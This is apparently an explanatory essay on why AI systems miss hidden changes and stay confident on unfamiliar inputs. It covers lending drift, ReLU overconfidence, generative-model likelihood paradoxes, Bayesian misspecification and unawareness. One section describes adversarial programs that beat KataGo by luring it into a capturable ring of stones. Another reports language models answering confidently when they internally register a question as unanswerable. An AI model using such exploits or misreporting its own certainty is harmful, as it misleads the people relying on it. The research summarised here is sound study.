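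Banerjee and Gupta also found that much of the reputation of earlier methods came from two lenient scoring practices. One uses the correct answers to count missed anomalies as detected, and the other sets the alarm threshold using the test data. When both were used, even methods that had learned nothing could match or beat the established ones, which did much worse on the new benchmarks when neither was used.

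Paper Notes reports F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of events detected, on a scale from 0 to 100. On one aircraft simulation, the new method scored 92, compared with 80 for its best rival. On the real recordings, it scored 70 against 58 for the blocked tube and 69 against 33 for seizures. These are clear gains, but the scores are well below the simulated ones. Simulated machines presumably follow compact equations of the kind the method looks for, so the real recordings are a better guide to its performance in practice.

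The approach suits machines because they can soon check their own predictions. A robot can predict where its arm will be in a tenth of a second, then measure where it actually is. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) does roughly this, comparing a robot's predicted next state with the actual one and treating unusual errors as a sign of changed dynamics. A change in dynamics can be seen as a concept shift for which the right answers arrive almost immediately. A lender has to wait much longer, because the next person's application doesn't reveal whether the last person will repay. Even with fast answers, a change in dynamics can still be hard to detect. *Model-free Anomaly Detection for Dynamical Systems with Gaussian Processes* (2026) discusses how detection depends on the size of the change, the noise in the system and the amount of data.

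### What restores visibility, and at what cost

If a change leaves no trace in a system's measurements, no future improvement in AI will let the system detect it from those measurements alone. But people choose what to measure, and they can usually pay for additional measurements that would reveal a particular change.

The most direct way to detect such a change is to check outcomes. Suppose the lender looks up 30 completed loans to hotel and restaurant workers and sounds an alarm if three or more have defaulted. At the old default rate of 2%, this produces a false alarm about 2% of the time. At the new rate of 20%, it detects the change about 96% of the time. The check takes little work, but the lender has to wait for the outcomes and keeps approving loans in the meantime. Solozobov puts the delay at 12 to 36 months for consumer credit and 30 to 180 days for fraud. In other fields, someone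 has to label each case with the correct answer by hand. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) calls it unrealistic to do this for every case in a fast-moving stream, and describes methods that need labels for only some cases.

Outcomes help a monitor detect a change only if it records the part of them that changed. If defaults among hotel and restaurant workers rose from 4 to 40 while those among the lender's other 800 customers fell from 40 to 4, the total would stay at 44, and a monitor that tracked only the total would miss both changes. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) proves a general version of this in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*. The proof covers a family of monitors that give each case a score, which may take the outcome into account, and then watch for changes in the scores. If the cases are independent of one another and a change does not alter the distribution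 of the scores, every monitor in the family that uses that score will miss it.

Sometimes a monitor misses a change that does no harm. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) simulated a change that moved the inputs so far that the old and new data formed two separate clusters, while the right answer for any given input stayed the same. The monitor did not react, and the predictions remained as reliable as before. This example is the reverse of hidden concept shift, although Solozobov cites the paper as a formal account of it.

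Adding a sensor can make a hidden change visible in the inputs. If applicants let the lender see their current wages, the collapse in tourism would show up within a month or so, long before the first defaults. This costs money and reduces applicants' privacy, and someone has to guess in advance which condition will matter. The lender would also still need outcomes, or an assumption, to estimate how many people with falling wages will default. Changes that affect neither the old inputs nor the new one would remain invisible.

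The lender may also need to test its environment deliberately. Suppose it discovers the losses and stops lending to hotel and restaurant workers. If tourism then recovers, the lender cannot learn this from its own records, because the people it turns away never get the chance to repay. Its rule is now too strict, and could stay that way for years. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, describes a remedy, granting loans to a randomly chosen group whatever the model predicts, and warns that it can do economic and social harm. If the lender made 30 such loans of £5,000 and the default rate were still 20%, it could expect six defaults, which would lose it up to £30,000 and leave six people with debts they could not repay. Elsewhere a test may cost almost nothing, as when a shop that doubts its stock database sends someone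 to look at the shelf.

### Are such changes too rare to matter?

One could object that real shocks usually change the inputs too. When tourism collapses, for example, more waiters apply for loans, and they ask for larger sums. *Time to Retrain?* points out that monitoring without access to outcomes relies on the assumption that inputs and right answers often change together.

The Lending Club data support the objection up to a point. Even before Solozobov altered anything, the applicants' recorded features had drifted well past the alarm threshold in every year from 2009 to 2018. But an alarm that sounds every year is not very useful. By 2012, when 16% of the loans defaulted, all four measures had crossed their thresholds and the combined alarm was at its maximum, so it could not reflect the rise in defaults to 27% in 2017. Solozobov describes this as a stress test, because a real lender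 would not use a 2008 model for ten years without retraining it. Retraining would reset the comparison and make the alarm more informative, but it would require recent outcomes.

Two more of Solozobov's scenarios are relevant to the objection. Both added the same random noise to the applicants' incomes and debts, and one also switched up to 20% of the outcomes. Each year, every measure gave the same reading in both scenarios. The measures detected the noise but not the changed outcomes. Staff who saw the alarm would have known that something had happened but not whether it had made the model's answers wrong, much like staff at the hospitals where sepsis alerts jumped in 2020.

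So changes that leave no trace in the inputs may well be rare, but changes whose harmful part leaves no trace are probably much more common. The four measures are fairly crude and finer ones would detect more, but no measure of the inputs can distinguish between two cases with identical inputs.

Fraud is a special case, because the people who cause the change want to hide it. A thief with a stolen card has good reason to make purchases that look like the owner's. Solozobov suggests that the most promising defence is to watch for disagreement between several different models. This might work if the thief's purchases differ from the owner's in some way that the usual measures miss. If they don't differ at all, the models will disagree as often as before, and the bank won't learn of the theft until the owner notices it on a statement.

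## Why a neural network stays confident on unfamiliar inputs

A network's confidence can stay high even when its inputs have clearly changed. One reason is how a classifier computes that confidence.

Suppose a packing plant sorts equal numbers of lemons and oranges by weight. Lemons average 120 grams and oranges 180, and the weights of each fruit follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 grams. Let x be a fruit's weight minus 150 grams, the midpoint, divided by 30 grams. The log-odds that a fruit is an orange (the natural logarithm of the odds) are then exactly 2x. The engineers train a classifier on fruit between 90 and 210 grams, so x runs from −2 to 2, and it learns this rule perfectly. Its confidence that a fruit is an orange is therefore 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

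| Weight | x | Log-odds | Confidence in "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 g | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 180 g | 1 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 210 g | 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 450 g | 10 | 20 | above 99.9999% |

The last fruit, at 450 grams, is probably a grapefruit. An orange of that weight would be nine standard deviations above the average orange, and a lemon would be eleven above the average lemon, so neither occurs in practice. But the classifier can't answer "neither". It only compares the two, and an orange is indeed about 485 million times more likely than a lemon to weigh 450 grams. Its confidence depends on how far the weight is from the 150-gram boundary, not on how many fruits of that weight the engineers weighed.

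With more than two classes, a network computes a score f for each class and usually turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

confidence in class k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K))

Scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the first class a probability of about 94%. Scores of −95, −98 and −99 give it the same probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Even if very low scores meant that an input matched none of the classes, the probabilities would not show it.

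### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the grapefruit problem affects a large family of neural networks. A ReLU is a unit that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the class scores follow a linear rule

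f(x) = Vx + a

where each row of V holds the weights for one class. The theorem assumes that no region's V has two identical rows. Then for almost any input x, and any ε above zero, there is a number α large enough that the network gives some class a confidence of at least 1 − ε on the input αx. As α grows, the confidence approaches 100%.

In the proof, an input moves away from zero in a straight line. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and unless two classes tie for the highest rate, one class's lead grows without limit. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which engineers often do to make a network less confident, slows this growth but can't stop it.

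The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness is bounded, so Hein and colleagues say the theorem does not directly apply to images. It also covers only networks made of ReLUs and similar parts, which excludes most current language models. Some classifiers avoid this overconfidence. The researchers proved that a radial basis function network, which computes its scores from an input's closeness to the training examples, gives every class equal confidence in the limit far from those examples. This kind of overconfidence is therefore the result of a design choice and is not inherent in learning from examples.

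To test real pictures, the researchers trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and measured its average confidence on other images. They trained a second version that also learned to give all ten classes equal probability on noise pictures they had altered to provoke high confidence.

| Test pictures | Ordinary training | With noise training |
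|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same ten kinds | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Photographs from 100 other categories | 76% | 76% |
| Random noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |

Confidence dropped on unfamiliar pictures, so it gives some indication of whether a picture is familiar, but when all ten possible answers are wrong, a network should give each about 10%. The extra training did not reduce accuracy on the original task, and it worked well on noise and house numbers. It made no difference on photographs of other everyday objects, which are much more likely than noise to appear in ordinary use.

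### Why a model of the inputs can prefer foreign ones

Engineers might detect unfamiliar inputs with a second, generative model, which estimates how likely each input is, and withhold the classifier's answer when that likelihood is low. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can fail completely. The researchers trained a generative model called Glow on the CIFAR-10 photographs, then used it to score pictures of house numbers. The scores were in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits needed to store each colour value using the model, so a lower score means a more likely picture. New photographs of animals and vehicles averaged 3.46, while house numbers averaged 2.39. Each picture has 3,072 colour values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits. Under the model, a typical house number was therefore more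 likely than a typical new animal or vehicle photograph by a factor of around 2 to the power of 3,300.

A Glow model trained on pictures of clothes also assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits than to clothes, and two other types of generative model made both mistakes. The effect runs only one way, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to the animals and vehicles.

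Nalisnick and colleagues traced the difference partly to the variance of the data, which is smaller for images of house numbers. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, attribute it to the images' simplicity, because models like Glow concentrate simple images where the likelihood is highest. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) describes a strong link between an image's likelihood and how much ordinary compression software can shrink it, with single-colour images receiving the highest likelihoods.

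Yet a model trained on animals generates pictures that look like animals and never house numbers. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) accounts for this by distinguishing density from probability. The model assigns each picture a density, but the probability of generating a certain kind of picture also depends on how much space that kind occupies. A bell curve in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but so little of the space is near the centre that almost every random draw lands about 55 standard deviations away. House numbers may occupy a similarly small region of high density.

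Together, these explanations suggest treating an unusually high likelihood as a warning too, but that does not always help. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) reports that for a model trained on faces, the likelihoods of unfamiliar kinds of photographs overlapped so much with those of new faces that no test based on likelihood could reliably separate the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) found the same tendency to assign high likelihoods to images of house numbers in a diffusion model, a newer architecture used in many image generators.

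### Go programs that expected to win

KataGo, a free program that plays the board game Go, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network estimates its chance of winning from each position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, to beat it. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to examine 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

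The input includes the position of every stone, so it contains all the information needed to see the danger. Even so, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, then switched to predicting a loss, often just one move before the capture. Such rings of stones are rare in games that KataGo plays against itself, so it had few examples to learn from.

Searching further ahead helps somewhat. The adversary's win rate fell to 82% when KataGo examined a million positions per move and to 72% at ten million, though each figure comes from only 50 games. At ten million positions, a move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer.

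Training on ring positions works well against a known attack. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its practice games from these positions, and by May 2023 the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new version using only a short search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo was again searching 4,096 positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defences by training a new adversary against each.

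| Defence | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| A transformer network in place of the usual design | 65,536 | 78% |

These adversaries all used some variant of the ring. Another adversary made the December 2023 version of KataGo give away two stones, which it then couldn't take back because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so the network misjudged the position even though the relevant information was in its input.

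The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary beat the version from the nine rounds 81% of the time when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time when it examined 4,096. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that a network combining transformer and conventional parts cut an adversary's success from 70% to 24%. KataGo's public training run began moving to transformers in August 2026, so these win rates do not describe the current program. They also do not measure how often such errors occur in ordinary play, because the adversaries used up to about a quarter as much computing as their victims to look for them. The games do establish that a superhuman program's confidence can give almost no warning in a situation it rarely met in training.

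### Why language models guess

Unlike the fruit sorter, a language model can reply "I don't know". Whether it does depends on its training, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the usual methods reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

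The first stage of training teaches a model to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that after this stage, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. A program could avoid such errors by looking up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replying "I don't know", but it would imitate text poorly.

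Later stages of training could teach a model to decline to answer, but most tests discourage it. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing is always a better choice than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the researchers examined used this kind of scoring.

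"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and scoring a correct answer 1 point, a wrong answer −t/(1 − t) points, and declining to answer 0. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point by answering, so it should decline. A model that is 95% sure would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

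The arithmetic is sound, but it does not prove that test scoring made current models overconfident. Some evidence supports that explanation. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested successive versions of a model called Tülu 3. The early rounds of fine-tuning mostly made it better at declining unanswerable questions, though not at noticing missing details. The last round, which rewarded answers that a program verified as correct, made it worse.

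### Tests of declining to answer

AbstentionBench mixes questions that a model should answer with more than 35,000 that it should not answer outright. One of these asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise or have an answer that changed after the model's training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models. In the Llama family, larger models were hardly better at declining than small ones. Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning were on average 24% worse at declining than the models they came from, even in mathematics and science, and they often invented the missing information.

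Questions whose answers have changed since training most closely resemble a changed context. On one set of these questions, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to decline less often, presumably because a model that has learned more facts has more old answers to give.

The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores don't describe current models. Later work suggests the effect of reasoning depends on the training. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models decline more appropriately when training rewards efficient reasoning. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to give "I don't know" as an explicit final answer. Kirichenko and colleagues had already improved results just by adding an instruction that listed situations where a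 model should decline.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that most such tests classify the question and ignore which model is answering. Nobody can work out the dose for a dog of unknown weight, but a question about last month's election is unanswerable only for a model whose training ended before it. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested the second case with questions based on web pages published after a cut-off date. When the models could not search, 32% of their responses denied the question's premise, for example by replying that an event had not happened. In 9 of the 14 model families, denials were more common than admissions of not knowing. When the models had search results, this was still true of only two families.

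If a model is asked about an event that happened after its training cut-off, answering "I don't know" makes the gap a known unknown, while answering "That never happened" is a confident error based on a stale assumption. A test that counts every refusal as a success would miss this difference and give credit for both answers.

### Signals of ignorance inside the model

Language models often have more information about what they don't know than their answers show. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the reasoning that models wrote before answering than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to decline the unsolvable ones. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) traces the choice between answering and declining to particular model components.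 It compares how strongly a model favours an answer with how strongly it favours words that begin a refusal, and uses the difference to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. On some unanswerable questions, though, the model still favours answering.

A simpler method, which needs no access to a model's internals, is to ask related questions and compare the answers. Kalai and colleagues cite work that detects invented facts this way, and the three different birthdays would have failed such a check. All these signals are imperfect. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the written reasoning as refusals, they also flagged more questions that the model should have answered, because some models criticize their own reasoning almost routinely.

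In those models, overconfidence seems more a result of training than an unavoidable flaw, since the signal exists and developers can reward its use. But most of this evidence comes from questions with flawed wording or a missing detail. Internal signals also can't reveal a change, such as the sale of a mill, if nothing in the model's input reflects it. The model can still learn that ownership can change and look up the current owner.

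## Reasoning with possibilities missing from the model

A reasoner that follows the rules of probability perfectly can still become certain of something false if the truth is not among the possibilities it started with. A neural network's overconfidence is therefore not necessarily a sign of poor reasoning about probability.

Bayes's rule is the standard rule for learning from evidence. A reasoner lists some hypotheses and gives each a prior, its probability before the evidence arrives. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives the posterior probabilities. All the probability therefore goes to hypotheses on the list. A missing hypothesis in effect has a prior of zero, so its posterior is also zero, whatever the evidence.

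### A coin that lands heads 40% of the time

Suppose a reasoner considers only two hypotheses about a bent coin, that it lands heads 60% or 90% of the time, and initially thinks they are equally likely. The coin actually lands heads 40% of the time, and 100 tosses give 40 heads.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of exactly 40 heads | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% heads | 50% | 0.000024 | practically 100% |
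| 90% heads | 50% | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | practically 0 |
| 40% heads | not on the list | 0.081 | 0 |

Each head favours the 90% hypothesis by a factor of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and each tail favours the 60% hypothesis by a factor of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The final odds on 60% are

4⁶⁰ / 1.5⁴⁰ ≈ 10²⁹ to 1

The arithmetic is right, and if the coin had to be one of these two, the evidence would settle which. But the reasoner will now bet on heads at even odds, expecting to win 60% of the time, and will win only 40%. More tosses make it more certain, because on average each one roughly doubles the odds it gives the 60% hypothesis. If it had given the true hypothesis, 40% heads, a prior of just 0.1% and split the rest evenly between the other two, the same 100 tosses would have raised that probability to 87%.

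Berk proved a general version of this in 1966, which *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains. When the truth is missing, the reasoner's beliefs settle on the listed hypothesis that is closest to it. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

where p(x) is the true probability of each outcome and q(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. For the coin, D is about 0.08 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.75 for the 90% one. The closest hypothesis can still recommend the wrong action, as it does here.

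A longer list of hypotheses helps only if it includes the truth or something near it. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a similar result for models with infinitely many hypotheses. An infinite list can also have gaps that are easy to overlook. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses a reasoner who treats every possible proportion of black ravens as equally likely. Because there are infinitely many proportions, the claim that exactly 100% of ravens are black has a prior probability of zero, and seeing more black ravens can never raise it. If the reasoner instead gives that claim a prior of one half and spreads the rest evenly, seeing 100 black ravens raises the claim's probability to about 99%.

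The treatise's remedy is a universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express. This would close most gaps in principle, although it leaves out hypotheses that no program can compute. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so real systems use shorter lists of hypotheses.

### Confidence and fit

The reasoner in the coin example could have discovered its mistake without thinking of the right answer. Under the 60% hypothesis, 100 tosses should produce about 60 heads, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 4.9. The 40 heads observed are about four standard deviations below that. A coin that landed heads 60% of the time would produce 40 heads or fewer in only about one of every 24,000 sets of 100 tosses.

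This does not conflict with the odds of 10²⁹ to 1, because those odds compare the two listed hypotheses only with each other, while the check compares the winning hypothesis with the data. Confidence within a model can be almost perfect even when the model fits the data terribly. The fruit classifier that compared only lemons with oranges had the same problem when it was given a grapefruit.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that such checks are essential and that Bayes's rule does not supply them. They describe a model of how Americans' votes depended on income, which gave each state its own starting level of Republican support but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. When they plotted survey answers against the model's predictions, they saw a mismatch. They then let the effect of income vary by state and found that rich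 and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, they added ethnic groups, found that the larger model did not fit either, and extended it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

A check of fit is useful because it does not require anyone to have written down a model containing everything relevant. An ideal reasoner would arguably have listed all the larger models at the start, but Gelman and Shalizi say that in social science they have never seen anyone come close to writing down such a complete model.

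Checking a model against data has limits too. With enough data, almost any model will fail. If a coin lands heads 59% of the time, 100,000 tosses will typically give a result more than six standard deviations from what a 60% hypothesis predicts, though the difference hardly matters to most bettors. A check also finds only the kind of misfit it is designed to detect. A coin that gives 60 heads in a row and then 40 tails passes a check on the number of heads. When a model does fail a check, the failure doesn't identify the right model.

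Another approach is to give new evidence less weight than Bayes's rule requires. According to *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), a reasoner that does this can sometimes do better when the truth is missing, because its beliefs hover around the best mixture of the listed hypotheses. This would help if the coin's hypotheses were 20% and 90%, since a mixture of those can produce 40%, but any mixture of 60% and 90% gives at least 60%.

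### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Someone has to suspect that a list is incomplete before checking it for missing possibilities. Economists have tried to describe people to whom a particular possibility has never occurred, a condition they call unawareness. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of a doctor 50 years earlier who did not wonder whether her patients had AIDS because she had no idea that such a disease could exist.

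In the standard model of knowledge, a state is a complete description of one way the world might be, and Ω is the set of all states. An event E is the set of states in which some statement is true. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of it, and ¬ means "not". Dekel and his co-authors require three things of unawareness:

- Plausibility: if she is unaware of E, she doesn't know E, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E).
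- KU introspection: she never knows that she is unaware of E in particular, so K(U(E)) = ∅. She may still know that there is something she has missed.
- AU introspection: if she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it, so U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

The standard model adds an assumption called necessitation, K(Ω) = Ω. It means that she always knows whatever is true in every state, such as "it is raining or it is not". Together, these assumptions imply that nobody is ever unaware of anything. The proof is short:

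1. Suppose that in some state she is unaware of E. By AU introspection, she is also unaware of the event U(E).
2. Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that she doesn't know that she doesn't know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows U(E). "She doesn't know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the event Ω.
4. By steps 2 and 3, she doesn't know Ω. That contradicts necessitation, so she was not unaware of E after all.

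Weaker assumptions don't help much. Dekel and colleagues also assumed only that a person knows trivial truths about things she is aware of, such as "if it is raining, it is raining". Under this assumption, a person who is unaware of one thing must be unaware of everything and know nothing.

They trace the problem to the standard model's use of the same states to describe how the world might be according to both the economist and the agent. If an agent has never thought of AIDS, the states she considers should leave it out, but the economist's states must specify whether each patient has it. The theorem therefore shows that one common way of describing agents can't represent unawareness, not that agents can never notice what they have missed.

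Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, solve the problem by using a separate set of states for each vocabulary. In their example, a firm's owner knows the firm might face a lawsuit but has never thought of an innovation that might raise its value. A potential buyer has thought of the innovation but not the lawsuit. In the states the owner considers, the innovation is neither true nor false, because his vocabulary has no term for it. This structure meets all three requirements and keeps most of the usual properties of knowledge. It also helps to explain some trades. If the firm is worth 100 taler when neither event happens, the owner, aware only of the possible lawsuit, may be glad to sell at that price, and the buyer, aware only of the possible innovation, may be glad to buy. Standard models, by contrast, rule out purely speculative trade when everyone's rationality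 is common knowledge.

Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, defends the standard model instead. He argues that an agent who is unaware of something violates necessitation, so nobody can use that assumption to refute the model. He proposes revising the assumption to allow for unawareness.

These replies make unawareness a coherent subject to study, but they offer little practical help to the person who is unaware. The writer of the firm example has terms for every possibility in it, including the lawsuit and the innovation, but the owner has terms for only some of them and cannot learn from the model what to look for.

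### Adding a new possibility

Once somebody does think of a missing possibility, the reasoner has to fit it in. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for this. Ordinary learning removes possibilities and shares their probability among those that remain. Their rule works in the other direction, taking probability proportionally from the old possibilities and giving it to the new one. For any two old possibilities A and B,

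new P(A) / new P(B) = old P(A) / old P(B)

One of their examples is Columbus, who presumably allowed for sinking, turning back, losing some ships or reaching India, but not for finding an unknown continent. By this rule, discovering one should not change how likely he thought sinking was relative to turning back.

The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility should get. If the reasoner in the coin example thinks of the 40% hypothesis before any tosses, it can change its probabilities from 50% and 50% to 45%, 45% and 10%, or to 5%, 5% and 90%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't explain where priors come from either. In this example, including the hypothesis matters far more than its exact prior, since after 100 tosses a prior of 10% becomes 99.9% and even a prior of 0.1% becomes 87%.

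The danger is greater when the reasoner invents a hypothesis after seeing the data. "The coin was bound to give exactly this sequence of heads and tails" fits the 100 tosses perfectly. Given an equal prior, it would end up more than 10²⁹ times as probable as the true 40% hypothesis, despite being useless for predicting the next toss. A rule for adding hypotheses therefore has to limit the advantage a hypothesis can gain from being invented after the data. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) found that one proposal for adding hypotheses during learning loses the usual guarantee that beliefs will approach the truth, and offers a revised version that keeps a form of it.

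Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, questions the rule because a reasoner who finds the old list defective may have no reason to trust the ratios that came from it. A shopkeeper might think from past reports that traffic delays her flour deliveries twice as often as breakdowns do. If she then realises that the drivers may be inventing the breakdowns, she has a new possibility to add and a good reason to revise the old ratio. Schipper proposes letting the reasoner hold several priors with different degrees of trust, so that a discovery can make it switch to another. He still expects the original rule to be useful in economics, and it seems reasonable when a discovery leaves the old evidence intact.

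Schipper also points out that being unaware of an event differs from giving it a probability of zero. Someone who is certain that a mill won't close would be willing to bet everything she owns on it staying open, whereas someone who has never considered the question has no opinion to bet on. Software that has no entry for the mill closing will often behave like the person who is certain and place the usual order.

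### "Something else"

A reasoner can include a catch-all hypothesis, the philosophers' term for "something else", on the list from the start. This leaves some probability for possibilities that aren't listed, but to learn anything about the catch-all from evidence, the reasoner needs to know how probable that evidence would be if the catch-all were true.

Suppose the coin's reasoner gives "something else" a prior of 5% and interprets it as every other rate of heads being equally likely. Each possible number of heads from 0 to 100 then has a probability of about 1%. That is about 400 times the probability of 40 heads under the 60% hypothesis, so seeing 40 heads raises the probability of "something else" from 5% to about 98%. This is a great improvement, but "something else" now means only "a coin with some other fixed rate of heads", which leaves out a coin that someone swaps for another halfway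 through. If the reasoner instead leaves "something else" undefined, it can't calculate how probable the evidence is under that hypothesis, so it can't use Bayes's rule to update it.

Past surprises can sometimes help in estimating the chance of another. In one of Schipper's examples, a person draws coloured balls from an urn and expects red half the time, blue a quarter of the time and a new colour a quarter of the time. When a green ball appears, she divides the last quarter between green and colours she still hasn't seen. If new colours have been turning up at a steady rate, her estimate of the chance of another may be quite good, even though she doesn't know what colour it will be.

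A decision often depends on what the missing possibility is. If "something else" has stopped the flour deliveries, the manager might need to wait for a road to reopen, find another mill or correct a faulty database. A high probability of "something else" doesn't favour any of these responses over the others, though it can justify general precautions, such as keeping spare stock or telephoning the mill. Karni and Vierø (2016) model a decision maker who expects to discover consequences that she can't yet imagine, and who assigns them a probability and a value. She can therefore be more or less cautious about the unknown in general, but the value reflects her attitude rather than any knowledge of what she will find.

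### Knightian uncertainty in machine learning

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which they can't. Economists now call the second Knightian uncertainty. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term roughly for unknown unknowns in the broad sense, future events so new that nobody could have listed them. The paper argues that machine learning mostly ignores such events because its mathematical framework leaves no place for them.

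They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its standard framework is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state according to fixed rules. Researchers usually assume that the environment in use will be the one from training. They also tend to treat each attempt at a task as separate, so a robot may learn to work slightly faster by wearing out its motors, a cost that hardly shows in any single attempt. And the agent usually maximises a discounted sum of rewards

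G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps ahead counts for about 0.004% as much as the same disaster now.

Researchers have relaxed each of these convenient assumptions in some version of the framework. Lehman and colleagues object that someone must still specify beforehand how the world might vary. For instance, an agent can train on many kinds of task, but a person chooses the kinds. Lehman and colleagues also think that heavy training in a closed world can make an agent more fragile in an open one. Similarly, an aeroplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination is slightly more efficient on ordinary flights, but it may not be able to reach another airport if its destination closes.

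Lehman and colleagues contrast machine learning with biological evolution. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels crossed from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and spread rapidly, though none of their ancestors had lived there. Lehman and colleagues call evolution's method "diversify-and-filter". Organisms keep varying, each variant is in effect a bet on future conditions, and variants that don't suit those conditions die out. Organisms also create surprises for one another, so the testing never stops. Machine learning mostly relies on "anticipate-and-train", in which engineers collect the situations they can foresee, train one system on all of them and then release it.

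One of their examples shows why they expect generalising from past cases to be inadequate. An agent has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by the size and thickness of the cap. It then finds an unfamiliar species whose measurements resemble those of the edible kinds. A neural network will tend to classify the mushroom as edible, but a sensible forager will leave it alone because dying is much worse than missing a meal. The right action depends on the stakes as well as the resemblance, and a warning that the mushroom is unfamiliar would not be enough to decide what to do.

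### Objections to the argument

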